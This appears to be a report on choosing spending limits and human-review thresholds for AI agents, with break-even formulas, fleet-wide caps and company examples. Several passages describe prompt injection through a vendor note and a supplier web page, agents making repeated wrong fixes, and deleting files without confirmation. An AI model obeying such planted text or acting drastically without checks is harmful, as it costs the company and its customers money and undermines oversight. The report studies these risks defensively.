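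If a daily cap resets at midnight, an agent could spend the full amount at 11:55 p.m. and again at 12:05 a.m. Applying the cap at every payment to total spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

The retailer also needs totals for each recipient. A customer who talks the agent into six refunds of $499 receives $2,994 without any single refund crossing the $500 limit. A cap of $600 per customer per month would stop the second payment. The retailer should probably count refunds by bank account or card as well as by customer name, since a customer can open another shop account in a minute.

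Fireblocks' software for companies that hold digital currency and make payments with it combines several of these limits. A company can cap each payment and the total per hour or day, restrict the recipients to a list, and require a person's approval above a set amount. The company can also give each agent its own account with a small balance and top it up on a schedule. The agent can't spend more than that balance between top-ups, even if the company's other rules contain a mistake. This is especially useful because nobody can reverse the payments.

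Separate accounts keep one compromised agent from spending another's money, but the company still has to track their combined spending. Fifty agents with a daily cap of $2,000 each can spend $100,000 a day between them. Knight Capital's position limits covered only some of its trading groups and, according to the SEC, left out sent orders that hadn't yet been filled. The retailer could make the same mistake by counting only refunds that have reached customers' accounts. If payments take two days to arrive, the agent could approve two days' worth of wrong refunds before the total changed.

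Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one when no money is involved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. When the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, a check of that step alone finds only an approved recipient and an ordinary file.

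Their remedy is a separate monitor that records where each file's contents came from. If the agent makes a new file from restricted data, the monitor applies the same restriction to that file. When there is too little evidence to classify a step, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of treating the step as safe. In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of tests in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

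### When every copy makes the same mistake

Running totals matter more for agents than for employees, because a company often runs many copies of one agent, and they can all make the same mistake. When 50 clerks each misread a few cases, their mistakes will differ and partly cancel out in the total. But if the retailer changes its returns policy and the agent misreads the new wording, every copy may start refunding an $8 delivery charge that the retailer should keep. At 1,000 refunds a day, the retailer loses $8,000 a day.

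*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. If N agents each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, then the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². As the company adds agents, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays the same.

Suppose a retailer has 100 agents and each one's daily losses typically vary by $100 around their average. If the agents' losses are independent, the fleet's total varies by about $1,000. If the correlation between any two agents' losses is 0.5, the total varies by about $7,100. A company that tested one agent and assumed the variations would average out across the fleet could set its fleet cap badly wrong.

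Ross and colleagues measured the correlation by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios and removing the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was so similar across models that averaging any number of them could remove only about half of the variance. More capable models were more alike. In a simulated market, agents with accurate information brought prices closer to true value, but when they all read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Shared mistakes could be more or less common in customer service work such as refunds than in trading.

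Buying models from several companies gives only limited protection against agents making the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Those models are now old, but better ones may well have even more similar errors. A cap on the whole fleet's total works whether or not the agents share a mistake, so it is safer than relying on a mixture of models.

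### Letting the agent decide when to call someone

Some engineers think the outage agent shouldn't have a fixed threshold for calling people. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposes that agents respond to every alert and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. Tane, who is building a company on this idea, argues that companies set their alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is expensive, and so they ignore early signs of trouble, such as a 3% slowdown. An agent can investigate thousands of these signs cheaply.

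This is a good argument for lowering the threshold at which an agent starts investigating, but it doesn't settle when the agent should tell someone. Hochstein (2026), who writes about failures in complex software, disagrees with Tane about that in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about a complex one in which the agent tries to fix the fault and makes it worse, and people arrive only after several failed attempts. They then have to understand the original fault and everything the agent changed, possibly while the agent is still changing things.

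Some evidence suggests that agents can do much of the work of handling incidents. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a vendor's account of its own product, reports that the agent handled half of one customer's incidents from start to finish. It doesn't cover what happened with the other half.

The team behind Kiro, AWS's coding tool, gives its agent less freedom. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a case in which the agent diagnosed a problem at 2:46 on a Sunday morning, less than 14 minutes after the alarm, and an engineer decided what to do. Only about 3% of the agent's actions did anything other than read data. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent with permission to make changes, so the Kiro team's success is weak evidence against it.

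The disagreement depends mostly on whether an agent can tell that an incident is beyond its ability to fix. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes models as excellent at reading logs but still prone to confusing correlation with causation. An agent that does this may mistake a new problem for a familiar one and keep applying the wrong fix, so Tane's rule would fail when the retailer most needs a person. Agents also don't always pause before drastic steps. In one *AgentAbstain* (2026) test, a model told to delete every file in a folder did so without asking for confirmation.

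Tane suggests giving an agent read-only access to the company's noisiest alert for two weeks and counting how often the engineers reach a conclusion the agent didn't. This is an easy way to find out whether the agent can handle routine alerts, but two weeks of them may not include an incident of the kind Hochstein has in mind.

The retailer can let the agent page the duty manager whenever it recognizes a problem it can't solve, and have a separate program page the manager after two failed fixes if the agent hasn't already. Suppose the checkout is losing $200 a minute and the agent tries a new fix every ten minutes. The first does nothing, and the second doubles the loss to $400 a minute. If the agent pages the manager only after a third fix fails, the manager joins at minute 30, after $8,000 in losses and with three changes to untangle. With the separate program, the manager joins at minute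 20, after $4,000 in losses.

The separate program should also be able to suspend the agent's permission to make changes, so that the manager doesn't have to compete with the agent. OpenAI's guide is stricter still. It would limit automated responses to containment steps that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human responders.

Either way, the person who answers may be out of practice. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers learn how their systems fail by dealing with routine incidents, which agents now take over. The retailer could have its engineers handle some of the easy faults themselves during the day, when a slower repair does little harm and the agent is there to help.

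## Calculating where the limit should be

Asking a person about an agent's action is worthwhile if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. The break-even threshold is the size of possible loss at which these amounts are equal. A company can calculate it from four numbers, two of which take some work to measure.

### The break-even formula

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has probability p of being wrong and would lose the retailer L dollars if it were wrong. Without a review, the retailer loses p·L dollars on average.

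A review prevents part of that loss. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong actions put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. The recoverable share, s, is the part of the loss that the company can still avoid or reverse when a person learns of it. At an approval gate s is 1, because the action hasn't happened yet. For a notification that someone reads late, it might be 0.25. So a review saves p·d·s·L on average. It costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay, and it pays when

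p·d·s·L > c

Dividing both sides by p·d·s gives the break-even threshold:

L* = c / (p·d·s)

For a large refund, c might be $15: $10 for ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, plus $5 for keeping the customer waiting. If 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the reviewer stops 80% of those, L* is 15 / (0.02 × 0.8 × 1), or $937.50. The retailer should review refunds that could cost it more than this and let the agent issue the others without review.

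| Situation | c | p | d | s | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a good reviewer | $15 | 2% | 0.8 | 1 | $937.50 |
| Late notice to the same reviewer | $15 | 2% | 0.8 | 0.25 | $3,750 |
| Approval by a weak reviewer | $15 | 2% | 0.136 | 1 | about $5,515 |
| Approval by a good reviewer of a more accurate agent | $15 | 0.5% | 0.8 | 1 | $3,750 |
| Approval by a manager who has to be woken | $100 | 2% | 0.8 | 1 | $6,250 |

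L is the possible loss, not the payment, so for an order that the retailer can cancel, it is only the cancellation fee.

The retailer can use the same arithmetic to choose between a notification and an approval gate. Suppose reading a message costs $10 of the manager's time, and holding the action until the manager replies costs another $200 in lost sales. With p at 2% and d at 0.8, a notification that lets the retailer recover a quarter of the loss saves 0.4% of L, which exceeds the $10 cost when L is above $2,500. An approval gate saves 1.6% of L but costs $210. It is better than a notification only when the extra 1.2% of L exceeds the extra $200, or when L is above about $16,700. The retailer would let the agent act alone up to $2,500, notify the manager between $2,500 and $16,700, and require approval beyond that. If waiting costs only $5, approval is the better choice wherever either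 one is worth its cost, so no range remains for notification.

The retailer can also check its existing $5,000 rule for notifying the duty manager. Suppose waking the manager costs $100, the manager would catch 80% of wrong fixes, and a quarter of the loss is still recoverable when they do. A $5,000 threshold is right if 10% of the outage agent's fixes are wrong, but it should be $25,000 if only 2% are wrong and $2,500 if 20% are.

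### What a weak reviewer changes

The 13.6% catch rate in the table comes from a study of dangerous computer commands, not payments. At that rate, the break-even threshold rises from $937.50 to about $5,515. The higher threshold doesn't justify giving the agent more freedom, because the agent is as likely to be wrong as before. The threshold rises because asking this reviewer about a $3,000 action costs $15 and saves only about $8.

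Large actions remain dangerous even when review is worth its cost. A $50,000 payment with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $1,000. The good reviewer reduces that to $200. The weak reviewer reduces it to $864, which easily justifies the $15 cost of review but leaves most of the risk. With the weak reviewer, the remaining loss and the review together cost $879, so if the payment is worth less than that to the company, the agent shouldn't make it, with or without approval. The company would do better to find a stronger check, split the payment into stages, or set a hard cap.

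A company that sets its limit from a reliability target should send more cases to people when its reviewers are weaker, whereas a calculation based on cost would have it send fewer. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases an agent must pass to people for the whole system to be reliable enough. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases going to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. Of the 496 policies in the test, 311 sent every case to a person. Each mistake a reviewer misses uses up part of the permitted errors, so the agent has to act alone less often to compensate. Both calculations are correct, but a company should know which one it is using before it changes a limit because its reviewers are weaker than it thought.

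Review can also increase the error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a version of the formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the software is right, r is the error rate after review (including errors the reviewer introduces), c is the cost of review, and L is the loss from an error. If the software misreads 2% of invoice totals and a clerk who retypes them leaves 3% wrong, review isn't worthwhile, however large the loss.

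At an approval gate, the reviewer's equivalent mistake is refusing a correct action. The retailer can add the expected cost of this mistake to c. If the reviewer refuses 1% of correct refunds and each of these refusals costs $100 in apologies and repeated work, c rises by about $1 and the threshold rises from $937.50 to about $1,000.

### A threshold for confidence

Some companies ask the agent how sure it is and involve a person when it isn't sure enough. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the best level for such a rule. If asking a person costs c_l and a wrong action costs c_w, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

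τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w

To derive this, let q be the chance that the agent is right. Acting costs (1 − q)·c_w on average and asking costs c_l, so the two are equal when q = 1 − c_l/c_w. This is the break-even formula solved for the error rate instead of the loss, assuming the reviewer catches every error in time. If the reviewer misses some errors or catches them too late, the threshold becomes 1 − c/(d·s·L). With the good reviewer and a loss of $937.50, the threshold is 98%, which matches the 2% error rate used earlier.

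If a perfect reviewer costs $15 per review, the agent should be 97% sure before it acts alone on a $500 refund and 99.7% sure for a $5,000 one. A single confidence level for all refunds would therefore be too strict for small ones or too loose for large ones.

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which a pattern-recognition program answers only if its probability of being right is more than one minus the ratio of the cost of declining to the cost of an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need an exact probability for this. If declining costs a fifth as much as an error, the program only has to know that it is more than 80% likely to be right, not whether the figure is 88% or 96%. This helps less when the threshold is 99.7%, since few systems can tell 99.5%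 from 99.9%.

Chow's rule is no longer the best one if the probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, adds that separate thresholds help when a model is more accurate on some cases than others, but setting them takes more data. The retailer might have one threshold for damaged goods, where a photograph settles most claims, and a stricter one for parcels that customers say never arrived.

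The survey also distinguishes ambiguous cases, in which the evidence points both ways, from novel ones, which are unlike anything in the training data. A model may give a wrong answer with high confidence in a novel case, so a confidence threshold can miss it. A separate program that compares each case with past ones can help, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence score.

### How well models know when to ask

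DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models follow anything like the optimal rule. Using records of real human decisions, they had eight models predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

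In most runs the model also received a hint with a known accuracy, such as a statement that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied that accuracy to estimate the level at which each model asked for help half the time, and treated that level as the model's implicit threshold. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would ask for help more than half the time even if it were certain to be right.

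A model's size and maker were poor predictors of its threshold. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, 38 points higher than that of its larger counterpart. In the Qwen family, the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% compared with 56% for the smaller one. All of these models are now old, so their exact thresholds matter little. But a company that switches from one version of a model to the next could find that its agent asks for help far more or far less often, even though its written rules haven't changed.

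The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. An agent that overstates its accuracy by five points effectively lowers its threshold by five points. On a $500 refund, it would stop asking for review at a 92% chance of being right instead of 97%. If it were 93% likely to be right, it would risk an expected loss of $35 to save a $15 review.

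Telling the models about costs helped some of them. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking, the right confidence threshold for acting without asking was 75%. The small Qwen model chose correctly between acting and asking 62.0% of the time at first, 63.9% when told the costs, 61.9% when allowed to reason at length without them, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

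Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did better still. The researchers trained the small Qwen model on worked answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which it hadn't trained on. Without the hint, however, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its score fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio.

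So the model had learned the arithmetic but still couldn't accurately estimate its error rate. A company can easily do the arithmetic with ordinary software. The retailer should measure the agent's error rate for each kind of refund, put those rates in the program that checks refunds, and treat any uncertainty the agent reports as an extra reason to ask a person.

### When one mistake leads to more

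The break-even formula treats each action separately, but some mistakes repeat until someone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. Hidden text on a supplier's web page tells the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price, all within its limit, before the monthly review.

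Their model for such cases asks what share of actions, a, an agent should take without review. Reviewing one action costs c_r. An unreviewed action does expected harm h, and β measures how much that harm grows as more of the other actions also go unreviewed. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions and the second is the harm from the unreviewed ones. To find the cheapest share, set the slope of T to zero. The slope is −c_r + h + 2βha, so

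a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)

With β at 1.5 and h at 0.3 of the review cost, a* is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions. With h at 0.8 of the review cost, a* falls to 0.2/2.4, or 0.08. If h equals or exceeds the review cost, a person should review everything. If h is a quarter of the review cost or less, the formula gives 1 or more, and no actions need review.

In dollars, with a $15 review, the two examples look quite different.

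| Expected harm per unreviewed action | Best share without review | Cost per action if people review everything | Cost at the best share | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 78% | $15.00 | $10.92 | $11.25 |
| $12.00 | 8% | $15.00 | $14.88 | $30.00 |

For the low-harm agent, the exact optimum saves 33 cents per action compared with no review. For the high-harm agent, dropping review doubles the cost, while reviewing everything costs only 12 cents more than the optimum. A company that doesn't know which kind of agent it has should start by reviewing everything.

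If β is zero, mistakes don't spread and the best share is either all or nothing. Factories have long used this idea. Under W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, described in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, a buyer should inspect either every incoming part or none if certain conditions hold.

Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so the 78% and 8% only illustrate its shape. The model also assumes that a reviewed action does no harm and that all actions are alike. Still, it corrects a gap in the break-even formula, which would leave every small order unreviewed. Suppose a person checks a random fifth of the purchasing agent's orders and recognizes 80% of the overpriced ones they check. The chance of finding the problem within the first ten orders is about 83%. The retailer should therefore combine a threshold for large actions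 with a random sample of small ones.

### Losses that an average hides

Expected loss does not distinguish between frequent small losses and a rare huge one with the same average. Suppose the outage agent changes database settings ten times a day, and each change has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying records worth $1 million. The expected loss per change is $10. A review that costs $15 and catches 80% of bad changes prevents $8 of expected loss, so under the break-even formula the retailer should skip it. Over a year, skipping the reviews would save the retailer about $25,500 on average, but it would run a 3.6% risk of losing $1 million.

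A large company might reasonably take that risk, but a retailer with $600,000 in the bank shouldn't. It needs a second limit based on how much it can afford to lose, not on averages. Where it can, the retailer should make losses above that amount impossible, for example by keeping a backup that the agent has no permission to delete. Approval alone would still leave a yearly risk of 0.7% with the good reviewer and about 3.1% with the weak one.

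Nobody can measure a 1 in 100,000 chance from a few months of records either. For possible losses on this scale, a company should assume that the action will eventually go wrong and ask whether it would survive the loss.

### Too few reviewers

The formula also assumes that someone is always free to review proposals. An employee who spends ten minutes on each can review 48 in an eight-hour day. If 100 proposals a day exceed $937.50, the retailer has to leave 52 unreviewed or add reviewers. Suppose the 48th-largest proposal could lose the retailer $2,400. Reviewing an action of that size saves $38 on average and costs $15, so a second reviewer would be worth paying for.

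When reviewers are short of time, the retailer has to choose which cases they see. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that a fixed review budget is best spent on the cases where the model's estimate is closest to 50%. That result assumes reviewers make no mistakes and doesn't account for some errors costing more than others. For refunds, it makes more sense to rank cases by the chance of error times the loss an error would cause. A $5,000 refund with a 1% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $50, so it should come before a $200 refund with a 20% chance, which has an expected loss of $40.

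Sending reviewers more requests than they can handle may let more mistakes through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw all 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw the riskiest 64%, 42% did. Turan assumed this decline instead of measuring it, so a company can't use the simulation to find its own best limit. The simulation does show that c should include the harm each extra request does to later reviews.

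The companies that use agents most have a severe shortage of reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work per week, and people review about 50 of them. At that ratio, the threshold for flagging mostly selects records for other software to process.

The amount of work for human reviewers also varies. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated audits on three sets of past transactions to find which ones a bank could safely approve by machine. For European card payments, people had to review 46% of transactions on average, but in at least 5% of the simulated hours they had to review all of them, because there wasn't enough audit evidence to approve any by machine. The number of requests varies too, so a retailer that hires for the average day will have a backlog after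 Christmas, just when the refund agent is handling its most unusual cases.

### When larger actions are wrong more often, or less

The calculation so far uses one error rate for every amount, which Deng's data suggest can be badly wrong in either direction. Among card payments approved automatically, fraud's share of the money was 3.17 times its share of the transactions, so the fraudulent payments were larger than average. For online purchases the ratio was 1.21. For bitcoin transactions it was 0.043, so the illicit ones were mostly small.

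The retailer should therefore calculate p separately for each band of amounts. If 6% of refund proposals above $500 are wrong because large refunds attract thieves, L* for that band is about $313, and a person should review every proposal in it. If only 0.5% are wrong, because customers send better evidence for expensive goods, L* is $3,750.

The limit may change the error rate. Once thieves learn that a person looks at every refund above $900, they will probably ask for $890. The error rate for refunds of $500–$900 might have been 2% before the retailer announced the limit and 5% a month later, so the retailer should check that band again after any change to the limit. It can also review some refunds below the limit at random, so that no amount is completely safe for a thief.

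### Measuring the error rate

A company can estimate p with a trial period in which people check every action before it takes effect. Suppose the retailer checks 500 refund proposals and finds ten errors. The best estimate of p is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%. With the good reviewer, L* could then be anywhere from about $500 to $1,900. That range is so wide that a threshold of $1,000 would do just as well as $937.50.

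A company can find no errors in its checks and still have a nonzero error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing n correct actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, an approximation by which a company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n after n checks without an error. Lonkar calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 checks without an error.

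By the break-even formula, to let the agent act alone on losses up to L, the retailer has to show that p is below c/(d·s·L), which takes about 3·d·s·L/c clean checks. With the good reviewer and a $15 review, that is about 80 checks for a $500 limit, 800 for $5,000 and 8,000 for $50,000. Because the evidence required grows in proportion to the limit, few companies will ever have enough to justify a very high one.

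These numbers depend on the errors being independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier's template can't count as separate trials, and 800 refunds under one version of the returns policy have the same problem. The trial can't show whether the agent would misread the next version. The retailer should repeat at least part of the trial whenever it changes the policy or the model.

Some errors also take time to appear. A customer may dispute a payment weeks later, so last week's error rate looks lower than it really is. Deng's method uses only audits whose results have had time to arrive, and adds an allowance for how much the error rate may have changed since. The audit rate also affects how many transactions people must review. For online purchases, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions when the audit rate was 5%. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2% because it gave enough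 evidence to automate more decisions, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6% because the audits added so many reviews.

Underestimating an agent's error rate is usually worse than overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error. If the reviewer believes the agent is ten times more accurate than it is, missed errors add 33.5 minutes per task compared with the right amount of checking. Believing it is ten times less accurate wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short briefs with nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

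### Measuring the catch rate

A company can measure the catch rate by planting errors, since ordinary records don't show which errors reviewers missed. The retailer could slip fake refund requests with known faults into the approval queue, block the payments further along, and count how many the reviewers stop. If they stop 32 of 40, the estimate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 64% to 91%. With p at 2%, that range puts L* between about $825 and $1,165, so planting 40 errors narrows the threshold more than checking 500 refunds does.

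*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes trials in which reviewers checked scientific papers containing planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found 2.6 of nine on average, and short training helped only a little. Checking a refund is easier than checking a paper, but a company that assumes without testing that its reviewers catch 80% of errors may be very optimistic. If they caught 29%, as in the second trial, the break-even threshold would be about $2,600.

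The same method works for software reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The retailer's fake requests should therefore include some with a missing fact, such as a refund for a parcel that the retailer has already replaced. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The retailer can make its fake requests more realistic by copying real mistakes from its trial period.

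Planting too many errors would distort the measurement. If reviewers normally see one wrong request in 50 and the test raises that to one in ten, they will probably look harder and score better than usual. One fake request per 100 real ones is safer, though a reviewer who handles 48 requests a day would then take about four months to see 40 fake ones.

The catch rate may also fall as the agent improves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who balances checking time against the time needed to fix missed errors spends less time checking a more accurate agent. If each error takes ten hours to fix, the reviewer would catch about 92% of errors when one draft in ten is wrong, but about 58% when one in 50 is. Below an error rate of about 0.85%, the reviewer would stop checking. The retailer should therefore measure the catch rate, d, again after each improvement to the agent, because using the old catch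 rate with the new error rate would set the threshold too low.

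## How companies choose their numbers

Few companies publish the limits they set for their agents, and almost none explain how they chose them. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because thieves who know a shop's refund limit can keep their fraudulent claims under it. Most of the available figures come from vendors' advice and worked examples.

### What companies have disclosed

The insurer Allianz has published one of the few real amounts. Since July 2025, its automated agents in Australia have handled claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in power cuts. The agents check the policy, the weather and signs of fraud, work out a payment, and write a summary for a claims handler. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, from November 2025, says that a person makes every payment decision, so the 500-dollar limit determines which claims the agents handle,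 not how much they can pay without approval.

It is less clear whether a person still approved every payment in March 2026. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* says only that possible rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Sending only rejections to people would be a reasonable rule, since a wrong payment costs Allianz a few hundred dollars, while a wrong rejection hurts a customer who has just been through a storm. Allianz also says that 95% of these claims are for 500 dollars or less, so the 500-dollar figure may reflect what customers usually ask for. In German pet insurance, software fully processed 49.7% of claims in 2025 and passed uncertain cases to people. Allianz gives no maximum amount for claims processed this way.

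In advertising, the clearest numbers are software defaults. Rijo reports that the buying agent published by IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, holds every booking for approval unless the customer switches on automatic approval. It also caps any single proposed transfer of money within a campaign at 30% of the total budget. Those were the settings in October 2026, and they are better evidence of what the programmers thought reasonable than of what advertisers use. The advertising platform PubMatic has its own budget thresholds above each buyer's settings. An agent that exceeds its authority stops, and the approver has to enter a one-time passcode. Rijo doesn't give the amounts of PubMatic's thresholds.

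Smaller companies set limits too. Maciej Michalewski, who runs a recruitment-software firm, mentions in *The autonomous company* a daily cap on the emails his agent may send, but he doesn't give the number. Ramp, which sells company payment cards, uses a $500 limit per purchase as an example in *How to set spending controls for AI agents*.

| Amount | What it limits | Who chose it | Kind of evidence |
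|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Australian dollars | Food claims that agents prepare | Allianz | The company's account of its own practice |
| $500 to $200,000 a month | A customer's spending on Anthropic's models | Anthropic | A vendor's limit on its customers |
| 30% of the budget | One proposal to move advertising money | IAB Tech Lab | A default in published code |
| $5,000 moved, $20,000 per purchase | An advertising agent's authority | Ad Context Protocol | An invented example |
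| Under $500 | One refund | AWS | An invented example |
| $500 | One purchase | Ramp | An example in a vendor's advice |

The table doesn't show how much any company lets its own agent refund or spend on servers without human approval. A retailer that copies the $500 from AWS's documentation is using a number that was probably chosen to make the example easy to read.

### Copying an employee's limit

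The quickest way for a company to choose a threshold is to reuse one it already has. With Ramp's cards for agents, each agent inherits the spending limits and approval chain of the employee who issues the card. If Bukhatir Group applied its approval grid this way, an agent set up by a department head could commit 50,000 dirhams, while an identical agent set up by the head of a business unit could commit 250,000, even though both would make the same mistakes equally often.

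An inherited limit also doesn't account for how many cases an agent handles. A clerk with a $200 limit per refund could wrongly pay out $10,000 a day. To keep an agent that handles 960 cases a day within that total, the limit per refund would have to be about $10, which is too low to be useful. Capping the agent's daily total at $10,000 doesn't work well either, because if refunds average $40, the agent would have to stop after 250 refunds even if all of them were correct.

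The clerk's limit probably also relies on unwritten safeguards. A clerk may lose the job after a careless payment, and will often ask a colleague about a strange request even when the amount is small. Ramp's other advice makes up for some of what an agent lacks here. It recommends cards that work once, for one merchant and one amount, which is much narrower than the employee's own authority. It also recommends that each agent have a named owner and that the company review its list of agents every quarter.

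### Taking a share of the budget

IAB Tech Lab's 30% cap would allow a proposal to move up to $15,000 in a $50,000 campaign and $1.5 million in a $5 million one. Scaling the limit with the budget makes some sense, since an advertiser with a larger budget can usually absorb a larger mistake. But the cap applies to each proposal, so four proposals could together move more than the whole budget.

A budget records what a company planned to spend, which may not reflect what it could lose. Suppose the retailer budgets $20,000 a month for servers and lets the outage agent spend a quarter of that, $5,000, on one incident. If the agent rents $2,500 worth of servers an hour, it would reach the limit in two hours, whether the servers were saving $12,000 an hour in sales or nothing.

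Budgets for AI are especially hard to use as a guide for setting thresholds. Ramp reports that the monthly costs of its biggest AI spenders jump by 50% or more in roughly one month out of four. At such a company, an alert set at 150% of the previous month's cost would go off about three times a year, even if every increase came from useful work.

### Borrowing from accounting

Accountants call an error material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on a company's accounts. A common rule of thumb is that an error below 5%, usually of pre-tax profit, is probably not material. For a retailer that makes $2 million a year before tax, the threshold would be $100,000, which is 20 times its $5,000 threshold for notifying the duty manager.

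In August 1999, the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), which warned companies against relying on the percentage alone. The staff accepted 5% as a first step but said that companies and auditors must then look at the circumstances. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, affects whether the company meets the terms of a loan, raises managers' pay or conceals an unlawful transaction. For example, the retailer's bank might require an annual profit of at least $1.95 million. If the retailer reports $2 million but has overlooked $60,000 of wrong refunds, the error is only 3% of profit but hides a breach of the loan's terms. The staff also told companies to consider errors both individually and together.

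Materiality is a poor guide to when an agent should call someone, because it concerns whether the accounts mislead investors, not whether a person could have stopped the loss. A phone call that would have reduced a $90,000 loss to $5,000 was worth making, even though $90,000 is below the retailer's 5% threshold. A company could still use that threshold as an upper limit and report any loss close to it to the chief financial officer. The list of circumstances in SAB 99 is more useful for agents than the percentage. A $2,000 payment that may be illegal should go to a person whatever the payment limit is.

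### Looking at past losses

A company can also look at what its past incidents cost. Suppose the retailer had 40 incidents last year and two of them cost more than $5,000. A $5,000 threshold would have led to two calls. The retailer can use this history to estimate how often a threshold would lead to a call, but it needs the break-even formula to find out whether the calls would be worth making.

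Most companies also have few losses from agents to look at. Ramp cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises running agents had at least one incident involving them in the past year. Of those with an incident, 35% reported direct financial losses, or only about 23% of all enterprises running agents. The others would have to base their limits on the mistakes people and older software made and how quickly they made them.

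Rare disasters are missing from most records too. In July 2012, Knight Capital's records probably showed no loss close to the $460 million the company lost the next month. The retailer can improve its loss records by adding near misses, each at the amount it would have cost if nobody had noticed.

### Scoring the agent

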